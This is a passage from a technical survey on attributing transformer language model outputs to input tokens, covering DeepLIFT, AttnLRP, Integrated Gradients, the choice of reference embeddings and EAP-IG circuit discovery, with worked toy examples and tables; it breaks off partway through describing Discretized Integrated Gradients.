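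None of the three networks in the 2019 comparison had attention layers, so the results are weak evidence about DeepLIFT's error on a transformer language model. An analyst can measure that error on a few prompts by dividing each prompt into 12 phrases and treating each phrase as one player. Computing the exact baseline Shapley values then takes 4,096 model runs per prompt. The analyst can sum DeepLIFT's token scores within each phrase and compare the two sets of scores as Ancona and colleagues did. Both methods have to use the same reference and explain the same number.

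### Products in attention and gated layers

Transformers contain several operations that the Linear and Rescale rules don't cover. In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It multiplies one position's query by the keys of the positions it can attend to, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Many models also have gated layers, which multiply two sets of activations together, and all transformers have normalization layers, which rescale each vector.

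Consider one product, z = u · v, where u is an attention weight that rises from 0.2 on the reference to 0.8 on the input, and v is a value that rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. The product rule from the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint, which is also the two-player Shapley value, divides this change as follows:

- u gets (0.8 − 0.2) × (1 + 3)/2 = 1.2.
- v gets (3 − 1) × (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.0.

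These add up to 2.2. The ordinary gradient gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which add up to 3.4 because it counts the joint effect of the two changes (0.6 × 2 = 1.2) twice.

Software that replaces the gradients of activation functions but not those of multiplications will make this error. Anyone using SHAP's DeepExplainer or Captum's DeepLift on a transformer can test the installed version on this product. Scores that add up to 2.2 are consistent with the product rule, while a total of 3.4 means the software used the plain gradient. The multiplication in the test should be coded the same way as in the language model, since a library may recognise one form and miss another.

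The product rule gives exact Shapley values for one multiplication with separate inputs, but in attention and gated layers the same token usually affects both factors. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) with a reference of zero, the rule gives each input its Shapley value of ½ if the product is computed as (x₁ · x₁) · x₂. If it is computed as x₁ · (x₁ · x₂), the rule gives ¾ to x₁ and ¼ to x₂, because x₁ gets half the credit from the outer multiplication and another quarter from the inner one.

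### Softmax and normalization

Rescale applies only to functions of one input, but each output of a softmax depends on all of its inputs. If a token's attention score stays at 0 while the only other token's score rises from 0 to 2, the first token's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. Rescale would have to divide this fall by the change in the first token's own score, which is zero.

One remedy is to break the softmax into simpler steps. A weight is the exponential of the token's score multiplied by the reciprocal of the sum of all the exponentials. Rescale can handle the exponentials and the reciprocal, the Linear rule the sum, and the product rule the multiplication. This satisfies completeness but can produce absurd scores. Suppose there are two tokens and both of their attention scores rise from 0 to 5. The first token's weight is 0.5 before and after, and the two attention scores get these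 shares of the zero change:

| Calculation | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Softmax in separate steps | 18.55 | −18.55 |
| Sigmoid of the difference, Rescale | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Sigmoid of the difference, RevealCancel | 0.49 | −0.49 |

An attention weight always lies between 0 and 1, so a contribution of 18.55 to it makes no sense. It arises because the product rule combines the new exponential, about 148, with the old reciprocal, 0.5, which would give a weight of 74. With two tokens, the first weight can instead be written as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, and RevealCancel is exact on that form. With more tokens, the softmax doesn't reduce to a function of one difference, so this solution doesn't work in general.

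*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) identifies attention and LayerNorm, a common normalization layer, as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, apart from a small constant for stability and some learned weights. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient times input uses the gradient to estimate how the output would change if the vector shrank to zero. Because the gradient in that direction is close to zero, the scores nearly cancel. With a variance of 1 and a stability constant of 10⁻⁶, they add up to about a millionth of the output.

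A common solution is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. But it usually differs between the reference and the input, so a method that compares the two loses completeness. Suppose a coordinate (after subtracting the mean) rises from 1 to 4 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The normalized value rises from 1 to 2, a change of 1. With the standard deviation fixed at 2, the coordinate would get 3/2 = 1.5. The product rule gives 2.25 to the coordinate and −1.25 to the reciprocal of the standard deviation, which add up to 1. The method must then distribute the −1.25 among all the coordinates, because they all affect the standard deviation.

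### AttnLRP and other propagation rules for transformers

Much recent work on rules for these layers builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Ali and colleagues extended LRP to transformers by holding the attention weights and the standard deviations constant. This assigns all the credit for an attention output to the value vectors and excludes the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights.

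Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let credit reach the queries and keys as well. Their rule for a product of N factors gives each factor 1/N of the credit, and they prove that this is the Shapley value with a reference of zero. For the product of 0.8 and 3 from above, the methods give:

| Rule | Attention weight | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player Shapley value, actual references | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
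| Gradient times difference | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| AttnLRP | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The attributions from both LRP rules sum to the output of 2.4, not to its change of 2.2 from the reference. AttnLRP's equal split also doesn't depend on how far each factor moved. If the value had also been 3 on the reference, its two-player Shapley value would be zero, but AttnLRP would still assign it half of the output.

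For the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input. If xᵢ is the attention score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the credit that arrives at that weight, the credit passed back to the score is

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ).

With two attention scores of 5, both weights are 0.5. If a credit of 0.5 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the scores get 1.25 and −1.25, which add up to 0 instead of the original 0.5. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output works like a constant and doesn't come from the inputs. In this example, both weights would still be 0.5 if the scores were zero. The argument is reasonable, but the loss means that the token scores need not add up to the logit. Achtibat and colleagues also report that earlier rules, which forced the credit to add up at the softmax,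 could become numerically unstable.

For normalization layers, AttnLRP passes each output coordinate's credit back to the same input coordinate. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule by expanding the layer around zero and either dropping the constant term or distributing it. The rule preserves the total credit and avoids the cancellation that affects gradient times input.

LRP needs little special code because it multiplies activations by modified gradients. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) implement AttnLRP's product rule by writing a product as two equal halves and treating one half as a constant. This keeps the output the same but halves the gradient, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives each factor half the credit. Their implementation ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP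 software on a BERT model and about 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar shortcut on forecasting models. It averages the absolute scores over many examples, which shows how strongly an input matters but not in which direction.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that automatic-differentiation software records when a model runs. It starts from the output and processes each operation only after all of that operation's credit has arrived. This makes it easier to explain a new architecture, but it can't remove the layering problem. Any method that halves the credit at every recorded multiplication will give the inputs different scores in (x₁ · x₂) · x₃ than in x₁ · (x₂ · x₃).

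Attribution can also be lost when a method ignores positional encodings, which represent each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in earlier LRP methods for transformers. DeepLIFT avoids it if the reference has the same length and positions as the input, because the encodings are then identical in both runs and contribute no difference to explain.

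AttnLRP is therefore a Shapley method only at the level of one product. Within attention, the value gets half the credit. The other half goes to the attention weights, and the query and key share what passes back through the softmax, much as x₁ and x₂ shared half in the three-way product. The user also can't choose a reference. AttnLRP in effect uses zero activations, which may not correspond to any text. Arras and colleagues see the lack of choice as an advantage, because without known correct answers there is no way to tell which reference is best. For comparing the answers to two prompts, with one prompt as the reference, DeepLIFT with a proper product rule is better than AttnLRP, and sampled Shapley values are better still if the analyst has enough compute for the extra model runs.

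## How the choice of reference changes attributions in text

Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and the baseline Shapley value all leave the reference to the analyst, and for text this choice can change the scores more than switching methods does. Take a toy sentiment model that gives each word of a two-word phrase a number and multiplies them, s = u·v. As first words, "not" has u = −1 and "very" has u = 1. As second words, "good" has v = 1 and "bad" has v = −1. "Not good" therefore scores −1, which IG explains as follows:

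| Reference | (u, v) | Output at the reference | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "very good" | (1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| "not bad" | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| "very bad" | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The rows differ only in the reference. The scores in each row are complete, and IG equals the Shapley value throughout because the output is a product of separate features.

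Each row measures the effect of a different substitution. Replacing "very" in "very good" with "not" lowers the output by 2, and so does replacing "bad" in "not bad" with "good". In the last row, the phrase and the reference have the same output, so there is no difference to divide between the words. Changing either word of "very bad" alone would raise the output by 2, but changing both leaves it at −1. Someone who saw only this row might conclude that neither word mattered.

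### Tokens that match the reference

A token that equals its reference always gets an attribution of zero, as "good" does when the reference is "very good". The model may still depend heavily on that token. In this example, replacing "good" with "bad" would change the output from −1 to 1.

Much of the discussion of this problem goes back to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article about images in the online journal Distill. It gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference is all zeros, IG gives blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal. Pixels that have the reference's colour get no importance for the same reason.

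One remedy in the article is to use the valid image farthest from the input, so that no pixel matches. In the toy model, this fails if u and v must lie between −1 and 1. The point farthest from "not good" is then "very bad", and both words score zero again, this time because their effects cancel. The article's own objection is that such a reference still contains a lot of information about the input.

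Suzuki and colleagues measured how much each position in a BERT layer contributes to each output position. For each output position, they used that position's own input vector as the reference for all the others. This made every position's contribution to itself zero by construction, so they had to estimate those contributions separately, for example from a second run with a zero reference.

### The zero embedding

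In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so that "in the limit, unimportance corresponds to the all-zero baseline", but acknowledged that a zero embedding is not a valid input. They used this baseline on a question classifier and on a translation system, where they kept the real start and end markers.

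The argument is weaker for current models. Most of them normalize each vector before the first attention calculation, which removes differences in length. Under one common form of normalization, the embeddings (0.3, −0.4) and (0.03, −0.04) both become about (0.85, −1.13), so the first attention layer receives the same input for both. Length still has some effect, because many models also carry the original embedding forward and add each layer's output to it, but a short embedding no longer implies a small effect. An embedding can also be short because its token is rare, since weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks parameters that get few updates. Yet a rare word, such as a drug name, may be the most important one in a prompt.

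*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the IG scores of a question-answering model, and speculated that a zero reference does not suit word embeddings. Liu and colleagues used the gradient and IG with a zero reference to explain LLaMA-3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal". The gradient attributed the prediction to the word "Columbia", but IG gave disproportionately high scores to the earliest tokens. This is a single example, and it compares IG with the gradient instead of with IG from another reference, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the zero embedding.

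Researchers still use the zero reference. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) computes IG from it with 50 steps to look for the parts of a prompt that make Phi-3 models treat the prompt as a test. To exclude the fixed instructions around each prompt, it sets their gradients to zero and reports scores only for the remaining tokens.

Discarding the instructions' scores after attribution is different from keeping the instructions in the reference. In the toy model, suppose "not" is the fixed instruction and "good" is the text of interest. If the reference sets both words to zero and the analyst then discards the score of "not", "good" keeps its score of −0.5. If the reference keeps "not" and sets only "good" to zero, "good" gets −1, which is the full effect of adding it to the instruction. The second calculation is better when the instructions never vary,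 because its scores still add up to a difference between two outputs.

### Padding, unknown and end-of-text tokens

Filler tokens have embeddings in the model's vocabulary. The most common choice is the padding token, but models normally ignore padding during training, so its embedding may never have been trained. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token instead, because an untrained padding embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but because training or fine-tuning may have changed the padding embedding. Which concern applies depends on how the model was trained.

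Using an arbitrary embedding as the reference can reverse the ranking of tokens. If the padding token has u = v = 0.5 in the toy model, "not" scores −1.125 and "good" scores −0.125. If random initialization had instead left the padding token at u = v = −0.5, the two scores would be swapped. The output at the reference is 0.25 in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

Older models also have an unknown token, which replaces words outside the vocabulary. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists it as a possible reference for text, along with the zero vector, the average embedding and the mask token. The unknown token has the advantage of appearing in real sentences during training. But it stands for a rare word, so the scores compare each token with a rare word instead of with no word. Many current models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and have no unknown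 token.

Without a mask or an unknown token, researchers have to improvise. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how words combine to affect a model's output, which requires running the model with some of the words hidden. It hides them with a different token depending on the model:

| Model | Token that replaces a hidden word |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | A reserved token |
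| LLaMA-MoE v2 | The end-of-turn marker |
| Most Qwen models, including Qwen3 4B and 32B | The end-of-text marker |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | A padding token for images |
| OLMo 1 | A padding token |
| OLMo 2 | The end-of-text marker |

These reference tokens probably mean very different things to the models. A reserved token may have had no training, whereas an end-of-text marker usually separates unrelated documents. With an end-of-text marker as the reference, each score measures the effect of having a word there instead of the end of a document. The reference token varies within the Qwen3 family, so a difference in attributions between the 4B and 8B models could come from the token rather than the models. If the reference is an end-of-turn marker, any real end-of-turn marker in a chat prompt scores zero.

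### The mask token as a trained form of absence

BERT and similar models learn by filling in masked words, so the mask token is a more suitable reference than padding. It marks a position where a word is present but unknown. An attribution computed against it can be read as what knowing the word added, which is close to what most people want to know.

The mask is not perfectly neutral even in these models. BERT's training hides only about 15 percent of the tokens, so the model always has plenty of context. A reference made entirely of masks is therefore far from any training input, although the mask token itself appears in training.

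Madsen and colleagues make the strongest case for using the mask as the reference, for Steerling-8B, a language model they trained by masking. For each block of text, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 1 at random and hid that share of the tokens, so about a tenth of the blocks had a rate above 90 percent. They argue that the model learned to treat the mask as "no information at this position". In their view, ordinary autoregressive models, which only predict the next token, have no trained equivalent and never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as an absence of information.

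This is a fair criticism of the usual training objective, which never marks a position as empty, but it doesn't apply to the architecture. Someone could fine-tune an autoregressive model on texts with randomly masked tokens, and Madsen and colleagues mention earlier work that did this kind of fine-tuning. But the attributions would then explain the fine-tuned model, and the original might behave differently.

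The paper's own solution also has gaps. Each block has an independent masking rate, so training rarely hides all of a long prompt at once. For a prompt of five blocks, the chance that every rate exceeds 90 percent is 1 in 100,000. The paper also states that the IG path runs through states on which the model was trained, but training shows the model either a mask or a real token at each position, never a blend of the two.

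IG scores from an all-mask reference also don't generally predict the effect of masking a single token. Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the change in the logit when the mask replaces that token alone, and they require faithful scores to predict such changes. If the mask has u = v = 0 in the toy model, masking either word of "not good" removes the whole output of −1, but IG gives each word −0.5. IG divides the total change among the tokens instead of measuring the effect of removing each one alone, and training the model on masks won't remove this difference.

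The mask token is still the best filler for a model trained on it. An autoregressive model has no token trained to represent absence, so an analyst cannot use one to ask how the output would differ if part of the text were missing. The analyst can still ask why the model gave this output instead of its output for some other text, because real text is meaningful to the model without special training.

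### Average embeddings and sampled sentences

The mean embedding is meant to compare each token with a typical one. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, average all the input embeddings of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. This average gives a token that occurs once in a million words the same weight as "the". Weighting tokens by frequency can change the scores. In the toy model, "very" and "not" average to u = 0, and "good" and "bad" average to v = 0, so the mean reference gives −0.5 and −0.5, like the zero reference. If "very" is three times as common as "not", the weighted average is u = 0.5, and the scores become −0.75 and −0.25.

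Chen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the mean of a discrete feature usually has no natural interpretation. Their example is a reference person who is half male and half female. The average of tens of thousands of word embeddings is even harder to interpret.

Sampled sentences avoid this because each one is a real text. The analyst now asks why the output differs from the model's usual output on such texts, and averages the scores over the sample, as expected gradients does. If all four phrases of the toy model are equally likely references, the average score for each word is −0.5. The zero reference gives the same scores, but here every reference is a phrase that someone could type.

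### Choosing a reference by its output

The analyst can choose a reference on which the model makes a neutral prediction, rather than look for an input that means "nothing". Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the output at the reference is near zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the output itself and the reader can interpret them without considering the reference.

For a language model, this advice works best when the output is the difference between two logits, where zero means that the model gives both answers the same probability. A single logit of zero has no special meaning, since logits have no absolute scale. The probability of one particular token is close to zero for almost any input, so the advice rules out very few references.

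*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* uses near-zero output as an argument for the mask. It reports the model's output on references of different lengths that consist only of masks or only of padding:

| Reference | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

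The mask is nearly neutral for texts of 25 tokens or more, but not for short ones, so the check has to be repeated at the length of the actual prompt. Completeness requires the scores for a 100-token text to add up to 1.05 more with masks than with padding, regardless of the text's content.

A neutral output doesn't determine the reference, however. In the toy model, every reference with u = 0 or v = 0 has an output of 0:

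| Reference (u, v) | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| (4, 0) | −2.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row "good" even gets a positive score. Sundararajan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with images. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant". Using the altered picture as the reference would fill the attributions with artefacts of the microscope, so the paper also requires the reference to contain no signal.

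Researchers have proposed ways to narrow the choice of reference. For image models, *Best of both worlds* (2021) includes a reference that stays as close as possible to the input while making the model's output as uncertain as possible. (The printed formula minimizes a sum that includes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This would favour confident outputs, so the sign of the entropy term needs to be reversed.) The idea suits a classifier with a few labels, but a language model would be most uncertain if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability, and hardly any real text would make it do that.

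Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the search for neutral outputs. They point out that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for a completely black image, and that it is almost impossible to find an input that gives a chosen output. They therefore set the reference input to zero and accept whatever output results. The microscope example suggests that a neutral output may be too easy to find, and that the hard part is finding one whose input is also sensible. Their argument for zero also doesn't apply to text, because it relies on zero being the natural starting point for describing pixels, and embedding coordinates have no such starting point.

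An input that looks empty to a person is not necessarily neutral for a model. An experiment that Jiang and colleagues designed for another purpose illustrates this. They asked models that accept images to rate how concrete a word is on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the answers with human ratings. The typical error of one model, InternVL3, was 0.88 without an image, 1.00 with a white image and 1.70 with random noise. Neither image contained information about the word, but the noise nearly doubled the error.

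*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) combines the neutral output with real data. Hentschel argues that the question should determine the reference examples, and criticizes choosing them because they are representative or convenient. To explain why an output differs from the model's average prediction, Hentschel proposes using observed examples whose predictions are concentrated around that average.

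For text, this could mean collecting prompts for which the difference between two logits is close to its average, and averaging the scores over them. These references would be neutral and readable, but a collection may contain few suitable texts. In the toy model, the average output is 0 and all four phrases have outputs of 1 or −1, so none is suitable. The method also selects texts only by their outputs, so their subjects may be unrelated to the prompt being explained. Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral, uninformative reference may not exist, which seems likely for open-ended text generation.

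### Changed prompts and circuit analysis

A minimally changed prompt is not a neutral reference, but it can be used to answer a precise question, such as why the model answers differently when a patient's age is 70 instead of 30. All the other tokens are the same and score zero. Both prompts are ordinary text, and the reader knows exactly what is being compared. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, with matching words in the same positions.

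If the prompt and the reference differ in only one token, that token receives the whole difference in output, by completeness. This difference can be measured by running the model twice, without any gradients. Researchers who use changed prompts therefore usually attribute the difference to parts of the model instead of to input tokens.

Circuit-discovery methods treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and the feed-forward layers between them, and an edge connects one component's output to the input of a later one. A circuit is a small set of edges that is enough to perform a given task. The direct way to test an edge is to run the original prompt, replace what passes along that edge with its value from the changed prompt, and measure how a chosen output changes. This takes one run per edge, and even GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 edges.

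Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to the receiving component's input. The gradient comes from the original prompt alone, so it can be zero where the output has saturated. EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced in 2024, uses the average gradient between the two prompts:

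score(a → b) = (z′ₐ − zₐ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of b), with the gradient taken at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′).

Here zₐ and z′ₐ are the outputs of component a on the original and the changed prompt, e and e′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, L is the output to explain, and k runs from 1 to m. The changed prompt is the reference. If it lowers z from 2 to 0 in the earlier saturation example, L = 1 − ReLU(1 − z), the true effect on L is −1. EAP estimates 0 because the gradient at z = 2 is zero. EAP-IG with five steps estimates −0.8 if z changes at a constant rate between the prompts.

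EAP-IG is guaranteed to be complete only for the edges that leave the token embeddings. With enough steps, their scores add up to the difference in output between the prompts, by the same argument as for IG. The activations of later components need not change at a constant rate along the path, so the scores of their edges need not add up to any particular total.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour more faithfully than EAP's, although both overlapped heavily with circuits that earlier researchers had found by direct intervention. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, tests circuits of different sizes on several tasks and language models. It replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a changed prompt and measures how much of the original behaviour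 remains. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, including EAP-IG, and methods that learn which edges to keep.

These results support averaging the gradient between two related prompts. They are weaker evidence about the choice of reference, because changed prompts are used both to compute the scores and to test them. A circuit that explains why the model names one person instead of another may omit the components that make the model produce a name at all, since those behave the same on both prompts.

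### How much the scores move in practice

Nguyen's is still the most direct measurement of this effect for a language model. Prompt-token scores from two references, one that kept the model's earlier words and one that did not, had a rank correlation of 0.63. Switching from padding to a mask or to real sentences could change the scores more or less than that.

More of the evidence concerns images, and it measures performance on tests instead of changes in rankings. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three methods on 500 images from the ImageNet collection, using an all-zero image, the average colour and a blurred copy of the input as references. Higher scores are better:

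| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

IG's score almost doubles when the reference changes from the zero image to the blurred copy. The new spectral method scores more than twice as high as IG with the zero image, but with the blurred copy their scores are almost equal, and IG scores higher than the guided version. Much of the newer methods' apparent advantage therefore depends on comparing them with IG using the reference that gives IG its lowest score. A comparison of methods on text could mislead in the same way if it uses only one reference.

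The test can also favour a particular reference. The Distill article removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the correct class's logit fell. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise generally did well, while the blurred reference did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring. The article does not conclude which reference is best.

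Tests of this kind can miss large changes in the explanation. Aghababaei and colleagues compare zero, mask, padding and mean references on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They keep the special tokens in the reference and use two standard measures, the change in output after removing the highest-scoring words and the change after keeping only those words.

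In the toy model, these measures can't distinguish between two references that produce completely different attributions. Only "not" receives any attribution when the reference is "very good", and only "good" does when it is "not bad". If removing a word sets its number to 0, removing either word changes the output from −1 to 0, and so does keeping only one of them. Both references therefore get the same results on both measures.

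Comparing the scores themselves is more informative. An analyst can run IG on a few dozen prompts with each plausible reference, keeping the special tokens and the output value being explained the same, and calculate the rank correlation between token scores for every pair of references. Each run needs enough steps that numerical error isn't mistaken for an effect of the reference. If the highest-ranked tokens change, more computation won't settle which ranking is right, because each ranking explains the change in output from a different reference. For an autoregressive model, a changed prompt or a set of real texts is then usually a better reference than a filler token, since a reader can at least tell what the comparison means.

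## Interpolated embeddings that correspond to no text

Integrated Gradients (IG) depends on the path from the reference to the input as well as on the reference, and a straight line is an odd path for text. A model's vocabulary contains perhaps 100,000 embeddings scattered through a space of thousands of dimensions, so the line between two of them almost never passes through a third. For example, no word produces the vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token. IG moves all the tokens together, so with 50 steps it computes the first 49 gradients on sequences of such vectors and only the last on the actual prompt.

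Training on ordinary text doesn't test what the model does with those 49 inputs. In the earlier example, two models gave the same output on every subset of "not very good", but a difference between them that no typed text could reveal moved a whole unit of IG's credit from one word to another.

If the input and the reference differ in only one token, the interpolated embeddings don't affect that token's score, because completeness requires it to equal the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference. If they differ in two or more tokens, the scores still sum to that difference, but each token's share can depend on how the model behaves on embeddings that correspond to no text.

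### Blended tokens and broken sentences

Computing the Shapley value also requires unusual inputs, such as "not [filler] good", but each position holds a real token and only the combination is strange. Training data contains many fragments and garbled sentences but no interpolated embeddings, so the Shapley value's inputs are probably less unfamiliar to the model than interpolated embeddings are. Still, a prompt with nine tenths of its words replaced by filler may be far from anything in the training data.

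An input can be invalid even when each of its parts is valid. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes this point about genetic data, where moving each coordinate to a real genotype value can still produce a combination that no observed person has. It therefore builds its paths from the genotypes of people in the study. The equivalent for text would be a chain of real sentences from the reference to the prompt, which would be hard to find for all but very short prompts.

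However, blended embeddings can still be meaningful to a model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) reports that for Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and other models, an embedding between two tokens has a meaning distinct from both. In a related experiment, the researchers reduced the "duration" of tokens, a factor that scales each token's weight in attention. As they shortened four repetitions of "apple" in a sentence, Llama 3's count of the fruits mentioned varied between 1, 2, 3 and 4.

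This is evidence that models don't respond to in-between inputs at random. It is less reassuring for IG, because a gradient taken at a third meaning describes how the model handles that meaning, not the input's. Changing a token's duration also differs from blending its embedding, and blending two words in an otherwise normal sentence departs much less from normal text than making every token half filler.

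### The start of the path from a zero reference

To find out why IG gave too much weight to the earliest tokens instead of "Columbia" in the example, Liu and colleagues measured the gradients at different points on the path. Near the all-zero reference, the gradients were large at the first positions and fell off roughly exponentially after them. Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks, early tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

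Normalization helps to explain why so much happens near zero. Suppose a token's embedding coordinates have a typical size of 0.02 and the first normalization layer has a stability constant of 10⁻⁵ (both numbers are illustrative). At position α on the path, the normalized coordinates have a typical size of

0.02α / √(0.0004α² + 0.00001).

This value is 0 at α = 0, 0.53 at α = 0.1, 0.95 at α = 0.5 and 0.99 at α = 1. More than half of the change that reaches the first attention layer therefore happens in the first tenth of the path, where the embeddings are least like real ones. With the 20 steps used in this experiment, IG computes only two gradients there.

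The diagnosis rests on one sentence and one model, LLaMA-3.2 1B. Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on six models, with 1,000 narrative passages and 1,000 German–English translations. They replaced the 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct final token fell. The table compares IG with gradient times input on the narrative passages, with either zeros or padding tokens as the replacement. Larger values are better:

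| Model | IG, zeros | Gradient times input, zeros | IG, padding | Gradient times input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With zeros, IG was clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, including translation, within 0.01 in five, and clearly better in one (translation with Gemma-3 4B, 1.34 against 1.17). With padding, it was still worse on the LLaMA models but about equal on Gemma. Using twenty gradients therefore usually gave no improvement over using one. But the test doesn't show that early tokens were the reason, and it used only the zero reference, 20 steps, and norms instead of signed sums. This evidence is too limited to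 support the conclusion that IG "performs poorly for LLMs".

Using a zero reference on 120 questions, Nguyen found that the chat template's tokens received 36 percent of the absolute attribution, much of it on the marker that opens the text. This is consistent with the attention-sink explanation. Keeping such markers in the reference would set their scores to zero, but it wouldn't make the other tokens' gradients more meaningful.

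Other work on generative models disagrees about IG. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models, and found IG more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that methods designed for encoders, which read a whole text at once, are often unfaithful on decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right. HETA adds second derivatives and an information measure instead of improving the path. The paper reports better results than existing methods on four decoder-only models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of IG's straight-line path.

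### Jumps between experts

IG can lose completeness in a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer has several blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the embeddings change between the reference and the prompt, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. A jump has no gradient, so IG leaves it out of the scores. If the output rises smoothly by 2 and then jumps by 3, accurate integration gives scores that add up to 2 instead of 5.

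Nguyen measured this on 60 questions with the model OLMoE-1B-7B. The median completeness gap was 56 percent of the output difference at 20 steps, 121 percent at 50 and 47 percent at 200. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, the median fell to 37 percent at 50 steps and 17 percent at 200. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models showed a similar pattern. Freezing the experts is a reasonable fix, but it changes the function being explained, because the reference now passes through experts chosen for a different input.

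Training on masks doesn't guarantee an easy path either. Madsen and colleagues recommend the mask as reference for Steerling-8B, but Nguyen used a zero reference with that model and found gaps that generally shrank with more steps. The gaps were still 18 percent at 256 steps for the base version and 13 percent at 2,048 steps for the chat version. These results don't test the path from the mask.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a masked prompt as its reference. It interpolates linearly between a layer's activations with the prompt masked and with it present, and its scores add up to the prompt's effect on the log-probability of the model's own answer. The model can reach both endpoints, which is an improvement on a zero reference, but it may not be able to reach the points between them.

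### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes near real words. For a word with embedding w and a reference embedding w′, the method builds the path backwards from the word:

1. Find the words in the vocabulary whose embeddings are nearest to w.
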